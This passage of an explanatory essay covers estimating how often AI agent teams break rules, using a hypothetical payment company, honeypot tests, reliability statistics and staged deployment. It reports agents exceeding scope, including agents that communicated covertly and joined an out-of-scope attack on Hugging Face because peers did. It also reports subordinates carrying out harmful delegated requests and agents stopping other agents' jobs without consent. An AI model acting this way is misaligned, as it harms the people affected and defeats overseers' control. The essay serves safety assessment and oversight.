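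This is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't prove cause and effect, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The judge also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, where agents rarely noticed any harm, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

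The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the team. In one version, a coder became the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain over the original team, in points:

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
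| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the document and the lead was the most reliable remedy. Together they more than closed the average gap on the sepsis task and closed about two thirds of it on the news task. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The document seems to work differently from the lead. It barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it probably made each coder's own decisions more cautious.

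### Why these scores aren't violation rates

Both studies score how agents trade one goal against another, and neither measures the probability of defection. In the sepsis task, every run had to miss at least one of its two targets, so a team that saved money and a single agent that saved patients both fell short of their instructions. The 59-point drop means that the team's programs caught far fewer cases on average, not that 59% more runs broke a rule.

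An average also doesn't show how many runs went badly. A score of 40% could mean that every program catches 40% of cases, or that 40% of programs catch everything and the rest catch nothing. To get a violation rate, the researchers would have to make the 95% target a firm rule and the budget a preference, then count the runs below 95%. These studies give the payment company a reason to doubt the figures from its solo tests, but they don't show how much to adjust them.

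### Passing a task to another agent

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a rate by counting how often agents carried out harmful requests. They wrote 49 requests, such as one to find and extract personal data from a database, and gave each to six models. In one condition, a single agent received the request. In another, a principal agent received it and could pass instructions to a subordinate agent, which ran the same model and saw only those instructions.

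DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 30.6% of the requests when tested alone, but in the delegated condition its subordinate fully carried out its instructions in 77.6% of tasks. For Qwen3-Max, the figures were 14.3% and 63.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1% because its principal usually refused to delegate. Kimi K2.5 also did slightly better in the delegated condition.

Ying and colleagues introduced both delegation and pressure on the principal to finish, such as a deadline. When they removed the pressure, DeepSeek's rate fell from 77.6% to 46.9%, so the pressure accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

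The measure is also questionable for some models, because it counts tasks in which the subordinate fully executed its instructions even if the principal had removed the harmful part. GPT-5 preserved the harmful intent in only 2.0% of tasks, yet its subordinate fully executed the instructions in 36.7%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the principal often failed to remove all the harm, but some of those instructions may have been harmless. The finding for DeepSeek is firmer, because its principal passed on the harmful intent in 65.3% of tasks.

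An agent's partner can matter as much as its role. When tested alone, GPT-5 fully complied with 22.5% of the requests, but as the subordinate of a more permissive model, it fully executed 61.2% of the tasks. The same remedy can also have opposite effects on different models. A warning that the principal would be held responsible for its subordinate's actions cut DeepSeek's rate to 22.4% but raised GPT-5's to 53.1%.

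### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those studies shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person and compete for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Across five models and 77 scenarios, it compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone.

Teams usually did worse. In the computing task, researchers' agents shared a budget too small for all their jobs and were scored on the value of the work they finished, as a share of the best possible value. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% when working as a team and 64% when acting as a coordinator. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

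These scores measure performance, but the study also recorded behaviour that a company might well forbid. In the computing task, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. A solo test can't measure this, because there are no other agents' jobs to stop or shrink.

Some failures happened because an agent acted before reading a message. When agents placed a group food order or made a booking, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message was in its context in only 47% to 67% of cases when it acted. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed cases, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of them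 with the block and 45.5% without it. The payment company could use the same rule to stop an agent from releasing a payment while a message withdrawing the approval is unread.

Teams didn't always do worse than an agent working alone. When each clinic patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, a GPT-5.6 Terra team booked urgent patients and rebooked those they displaced in 89.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for its coordinator alone. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% for a coordinator working alone without them. More communication didn't always help either. Without the stricter instructions, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of clinic cases when they could share patient notes but not message each other directly, and in 69.5% when they could do both.

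### When one defection leads to another

An agent that sees another break a rule may be more likely to break it too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate during a security test, and many joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack soon took part. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but their reasoning often mentioned helping their peers. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

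Franco and Gershenson compare this to the spread of an infection. But the 90% doesn't show how contagious the behaviour was, because many of the agents also had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Some might have broken the rules without any example to follow.

A simple model shows how much spread could matter. Suppose each defection causes $r$ further ones on average. Those cause $r^2$ more, and so on, so one original defection leads to an expected total of

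$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r},$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is 0.5, the payment company's one expected unauthorised payment becomes two. If $r$ is 0.9, it becomes ten. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the only cap is the number of runs left. The chance of at least one unauthorised payment is still 63% in every case, since someone has to defect first.

Even a small influence on each run can make $r$ large if many runs are affected. Suppose 200 later runs read a record of an unapproved payment in the agents' shared history. If the record makes each of those runs half a percentage point more likely to defect, then $r = 200 \times 0.005 = 1$. The company could lower $r$ to 0.1 by showing the record to only 20 runs.

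Testers can't estimate $r$ from an ordinary clean record, because it contains no defection for the agents to copy. They have to plant one, for example by putting a record of an unapproved payment into the shared history and checking whether the next agent makes one too. If 520 independent trials produced no defection, the upper bound on the rate in such runs would be 0.57%. With 200 runs reading each record, $r$ could still be as high as 1.1. Lowering the bound on $r$ to 0.5 would take about 1,200 clean trials. These figures assume that a second or third bad example has the same effect as the first, which may not be true if repeated violations start to look like normal practice.

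### Testing with simulated partners

The easiest way to include team effects is to test each agent in its real role with simulated partners. Testers can write the partners' messages themselves or take them from earlier runs, including difficult ones such as a false claim that someone has approved the payment. If the simulated situations match those in the deployed team, the test measures the rate used in the union bound, and the company can add up the agents' rates as before.

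The match is hard to achieve. A recorded message stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas a live partner could argue, repeat itself or change its mind. The tester also has to get the timing right. If a scripted partner always sent its message before the agent acted, the test would miss the unread messages that Paliskara and colleagues found. A tester who thinks of each agent separately might also never write a message in which "approved" means only that an invoice matches a purchase order.

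### Testing the whole team

Testing the real team together avoids these guesses about what the agents will tell each other. Each trial is a complete run of the team, and it counts as clean only if no agent defects. If every trial is clean, the results put an upper bound on the team's defection rate. The same bound takes as many trials as it would for a single agent, and it requires no assumption about how the agents affect one another. The tasks and tools still have to resemble real ones.

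The trials themselves take much more compute. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through 74 scenarios with an Opus 5 team processed about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, the 2,995 trials without a defection needed to rule out a defection rate of 1 in 1,000 team runs would take about 138 billion tokens. Payment tasks may be much simpler than these scenarios, but every message adds text for other agents to read, so token use can grow faster than the number of agents.

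To show that its risk over its whole exposure is at most 1%, the payment company would need about 300,000 rounds without a rule violation, with each of its ten agents handling one payment per round. Testing the agents separately would also take three million agent runs, but here the agents have to run together and exchange all their messages, and each round needs its own copy of the shared systems.

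Checking every possible state of the team is impractical. Franco and Gershenson show that with limits on memory and computing time, simulating the whole system would in principle determine whether it is safe. But if each agent can be in $K$ different states, ten agents can be in $K^{10}$ combinations of states, which is $10^{30}$ even when $K$ is only 1,000.

A more practical plan is to run whole-team trials in situations where defections are common enough to count, and check whether the team changes the rate. Suppose an agent defects in 10% of honeypots when tested alone. About 200 solo trials and 200 team trials would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. If the rate did double, the company could no longer rely on its solo figures. If it didn't, the company would have some reason to keep using them, but only for similar tasks, because Mythos Preview's results differed so much between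 sepsis and news.

### When the team changes

A team's clean record may not apply after a single agent is replaced. Franco and Gershenson's second receiver is safe with every sender except the second. If a company replaced the first sender with the second, the pair would become unsafe, even if the second sender had a clean record with the first receiver. A model update, a new prompt or a change in who can message whom also changes the team.

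Adding agents with stricter safety instructions to a group could have unexpected effects. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) increased the share of agents with such instructions in simulated groups of ten. An index of harmful group behaviour fell when the agents spoke English but rose when they spoke Japanese. The index doesn't count rule violations, and the Japanese result didn't hold for every model, so this is only weak evidence about workplace agents.

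Testing every possible team in advance isn't realistic. If each of the ten positions could use any of three models, there would be 59,049 combinations. The company can instead fix the model versions and prompts, and repeat the whole-team honeypots whenever a model or prompt changes. Getting about the same results supports continuing to use the earlier bound, but a few hundred trials can't confirm that a very low rate hasn't changed.

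### Agents from other organisations

The payment company's agents may also deal with suppliers' agents, which it can't put into a test team without the suppliers' help. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The company can test the whole system by itself only in the first setting. In the second, it could ask for a shared test environment as part of the agreement. In the third, it may not know which agents its own will meet.

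Simulating these agents means guessing their models, instructions and goals, which their owners can change without notice. Some agents may have been built to deceive. Monitoring is also limited by missing information. Franco and Gershenson point out that a monitor able to read every agent's records could detect a violation split between several agents, but other organisations have their own monitors and may not share what they find.

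The company can't estimate how often outside agents will send each kind of message, so it makes more sense to test its own agents against the worst messages a red team can find and to limit what outsiders can send. For example, it could accept only an invoice number, an amount and a reference to an existing contract, with no free text. The company could then test the possible messages far more thoroughly.

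## How much deployment does an estimate justify?

A company that can't rule out defections can still limit how many runs it allows. After $n$ independent clean trials, the upper bound on the defection probability is about $3/n$, so the any-defection risk over $m$ runs is at most about $3m/n$. To hold that risk to 1%, the company must keep

$$m \le \frac{n}{300}.$$

With 30,000 clean trials, the payment company could allow 100 runs, or ten payments for each of its ten agents. If it accepted a risk of 10%, it could allow about 1,000 runs. Developers already take scale into account, though less precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google's safety framework as saying that small or private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large or public ones.

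### An even chance of as many clean runs again

The limit of $n/300$ is strict because it uses the worst rate that the test leaves plausible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, averaged over all possible rates instead. They asked how much longer a program would keep working after $t_0$ hours without a failure. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is

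$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this is one half. Similarly, under a uniform prior, $n$ clean trials give only about an even chance that the next $n$ will all be clean. After 30,000 clean trials, the payment company would have a 75% chance of making its 10,000 payments without an unauthorised one. To hold the risk to 1%, it could allow about $n/99$ runs, or roughly 300. That is three times the limit from the upper bound, but far below the 10,000 it wants.

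Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, but a more confident one doesn't remove the difficulty. In their example, software must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and engineers have tested it for 1,000 hours. One prior that leads to a 50% chance after the test already gives the software a 45.8% chance before it, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

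### What prior evidence has to supply

An assessor who chooses a full prior may add assumptions without noticing. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this because the assessor states only one or two beliefs, then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) set out the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

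Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next use is then about 1 in 95, almost all of it due to the 1% chance that the system always fails. Fifty clean trials would rule out a system that always fails and reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next use to about 1 in 1,750. But no number of clean trials can bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the assessor hasn't said how likely any lower rate is.

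Even when a claim of safety is very strong, a small chance that it is wrong can account for most of the expected failure probability. Strigini (2025) gives the example of 90% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, with a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The average failure probability is then about 1 in 1,000.

To justify a long deployment from a short test, the assessor needs some confidence that the failure rate is zero, or so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk over the planned runs. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much confidence the assessor needs in the simpler case, a rate of zero:

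| Future runs for each past clean run | Prior belief in a zero rate needed for 95% confidence of no failure | Needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |

By the same method, the payment company would need to be about 91% sure in advance that its agents never defect. Its 30,000 clean trials would then give it 99% confidence in 10,000 clean payments.

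Engineers might justify believing that a very simple program has a failure rate of zero if they have formally checked it. Bishop and colleagues don't think this belief is generally plausible for the control functions of self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and it is no more plausible for a language model. For complex systems, they suggest relying on confidence that the failure rate is below a very low limit. To add almost nothing to a 1% risk over 10,000 runs, that limit would have to be far below 1 in a million per run. Such a low limit would also be hard to justify for a language model, since even GLM 5.3, the most compliant model in *Unfinished-Bench*, broke document rules in 0.5% of runs.

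A simple program placed around the agent is a better candidate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing a machine-learning system with a separate safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The payment company could use a few lines of code that refuse any payment without an approval on record.

### A full assessment for the payment team

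Suppose the company's ten agents are copies of one model, and the company runs the model ten times on each of 3,000 scenarios drawn from its ordinary work. None of the 30,000 trials contains a confirmed defection. If the trials were independent and the scoring perfect, the upper bound on the defection rate would be 1 in 10,000.

But repeats of a scenario are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, which leaves about 5,500 independent trials. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. If the detector also catches only 80% of defections, the effective number of trials is

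$$\frac{30{,}000}{5.5} \times 0.8 \approx 4{,}400,$$

and the upper bound rises to about 7 in 10,000. The company should therefore allow for up to about seven unauthorised payments over its 10,000 runs.

| Step | Effective trials | Upper limit on defections per 10,000 runs | Runs allowed at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 clean trials at face value | 30,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Allow for repeated scenarios | 5,455 | 5.5 | 18 |
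| Allow for missed defections | 4,364 | 6.9 | 15 |
| Double for differences in deployment | (judgement) | 14 | 7 |
| Double again for team effects | (judgement) | 27 | 4 |

The two doublings in the table are judgements rather than trial results. The company might base the first on how well earlier tests predicted real use, and the second on honeypots that compare agents alone and in a team. Another assessor could reasonably choose a factor of one or ten for either. The company should report the figures of seven and 27 separately so that readers can substitute their own factors. The 95% confidence applies only to the first three rows, and only if the correlation and the detector's sensitivity are right.

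Seven is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Under a uniform prior, with 4,400 effective trials, the company should expect about two unauthorised payments in 10,000 runs, and the chance of at least one is about 70%. To justify all 10,000 runs at a 1% risk, it would need about 21 million clean trials with this test design.

The table also shows that the company would improve the test more by using different scenarios than by using a better detector. Replacing the repeats with 30,000 different scenarios would give it 24,000 effective trials and a bound of 1.25 in 10,000, while a perfect detector would raise the original 4,400 effective trials only to about 5,500. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that more computing power helps only up to a point. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but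 doubts about the test software and the scoring then became more important.

### Who sets the acceptable rate

The 1% limit is a choice, and statistics can't determine whether it is the right one. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes that regulators separate this choice from the testing. First, a competent authority publicly sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than the limit. This prevents a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the results.

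Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, which has a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. An authority setting a limit for agents would likewise have to consider how many runs all the users of a system will perform.

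The second stage of the proposal is less convincing at such low rates. Levy and Perl use the example of a braking system that recognises pedestrians, and calculate the error bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average. For an error of one in a billion at 99% confidence, testers would need about two billion billion sampled images. The example is a proof of concept, and they did not certify a real system. For language-model agents, Reid and colleagues note that there is often no consensus even on how to measure the frequency of single-agent failures.

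Levy and Perl's risk budget is easier to use. The authority divides the total limit among conditions, weighting each by how often it occurs. Suppose the payment company has a budget of one defection per million runs and assigns half of it to payments with a missing approval, which make up 2% of its work. The agents may then defect in at most 1 in 40,000 of those payments.

An acceptable rate also depends on the harm each failure does. Seven unauthorised payments of \$200 would cost \$1,400, perhaps less than paying someone to review every payment. Seven payments of \$1 million could ruin the company. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, subtracts the expected cost of failures from the value of the work, and sets separate limits for harms that nobody can sensibly price. The payment company might subtract the expected cost of mistaken payments and set a separate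 limit for leaks of customers' bank details.

The consequences of a wrong decision also affect how much testing is enough. The regulator in Kaur's example needed 9,204 clean trials for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and would need 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

If no feasible test can show that a system meets the required failure rate, engineers can sometimes change the system so that a higher rate is acceptable. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe such a case at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and later testing supported it.

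The payment company could do the same with its approval check. If the agents attempt up to seven unauthorised payments and the check misses at most 1 in 1,000 such attempts, the risk that one gets through is about 0.7%. The check needs 3,000 clean tests, which would be fairly easy to run because the company can create unapproved payments whenever it likes. If the company assumes 27 attempts instead, it needs about 8,200 clean tests. The calculation combines two 95% bounds, so the overall confidence is at least 90%. The tests should include attempts by the agents themselves, since an agent might find a way around the check that ordinary test payments wouldn't reveal.

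### Releasing the agents in stages

The company can start with a small number of runs and expand as clean runs accumulate, instead of approving all 10,000 at once. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes such a process for changes an agent proposes to itself. A change must first pass an offline audit. It then runs with limited traffic or permissions, and becomes permanent only if it meets criteria set in advance. If it fails, the operator restores the previous version, but this doesn't undo a payment already sent. For agents that can modify records, the paper suggests having a person approve each action or running the agent without letting its actions take effect.

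Staging the deployment lets the company stop after the first unauthorised payment. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, that could mean one loss instead of ten over 10,000 payments, provided someone notices in time. Staging doesn't make the first unauthorised payment less likely if the agent and its permissions stay the same. Under the uniform prior, 30,000 clean trials give a 75% chance of 10,000 clean payments, whether the company runs them all at once or in ten batches. To limit the size of the first loss, the company has to restrict what the agents can do, for example by capping early payments at \$500.

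How fast a deployment grows also affects how long an estimate can justify it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose record justifies five times as much future operation as it has completed. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year justifies five more. If new vehicles join at a constant rate from the start, it justifies only about another year and a half, because the larger fleet uses up the justified operation sooner. A company can copy agents much faster than a factory can build cars. If 1,000 clean runs justified 5,000 more, those runs would last 500 days at ten runs a day, but only five days at 1,000 runs a day.

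Some companies let an agent work unattended after a fixed number of approved actions. Ten is a common threshold, according to Taneja and Weber (2026), who work for a company that sells software for controlling agents. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, they calculate that ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 25.9%. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the next run fails is 1 in 12.

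One proposal is to set the number of consecutive clean runs an agent needs by the severity of the action. An agent would need 29 before it could edit documentation unattended, and 149 before it could change important business code. For 13 of the most severe kinds of action, such as reading credentials or running destructive commands, no clean record would be enough, because these actions can't be undone. Since each rejection resets the count, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would need an average of 965 human reviews to reach 149 clean runs in a row.

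Taneja and Weber also point out a weakness in their method. The runs they count took place under human review, so these runs only bound the failure rate with review, but the payment company needs the rate without it. The company can reduce this problem by recording a defection whenever a reviewer rejects a payment, and by never restarting the count. But a reviewer can still miss violations, or obtain a missing signature before the agent encounters the problem. The company can partly remedy this by letting small payments through without prior review and auditing all of them afterwards. The agents then work without a reviewer's help, and any loss stays small.

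### When to test again

A clean record applies only to the system that produced it. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update or change in the range of inputs. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies how deployment rules affect groups of agents, calls for recertification after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rules. It treats the test procedure, but not the numbers, as transferable to a new deployment. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically reducing a coding agent's autonomy when repeated tests or production data show that the agent has got worse, for example after a model upgrade.

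For the payment company, the list should also include new tools, changes in who can message whom, and changes in the work, such as a rise in the share of payments with missing approvals. An unauthorised payment in real use should stop the expansion, because the clean record that justified it no longer exists.

A provider may update a model without changing its name, or change the software that runs it, without the company knowing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK* that old logs no longer represent the current system after such changes. The company can ask its provider for a fixed version and repeat its honeypots at regular intervals, as well as after changes it knows about.

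Old evidence may keep some value after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to roads with fewer difficult situations. With 200 clean scenarios on the new roads, confidence in the vehicle's safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old roads raises it to about 89.9%, and further old scenarios would add little. The calculation assumes 90% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe on the new roads as on the old ones. A company that has just changed its agents' model or prompt would find a similar assumption hard to justify, since even a small wording change can make an agent much less compliant.

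Old logs are more useful when the company changes only a control around the agents. Suppose it adds a rule that ends a run if the agent tries to pay more than \$10,000. If nothing else changes and the agents don't know about the rule, the old logs show what happens in runs that don't trigger it. For the other runs, they show where the rule would have stopped the agent and whether harm had already occurred. But if the rule instead blocked only the payment and let the agent continue, the logs couldn't show what the agent would try next.

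Zhao and colleagues tested this second kind of rule with agents working in a simulated computer system. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether either of two such rules was acceptable. They then restored the system to the point of each refusal and reran only those cases. The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. The payment company could do the same if it saved the state of its test system before each payment. If it also mentioned the new rule in the agents' prompt, it would have to rerun more than the refused cases, because the agents might behave differently from the start.
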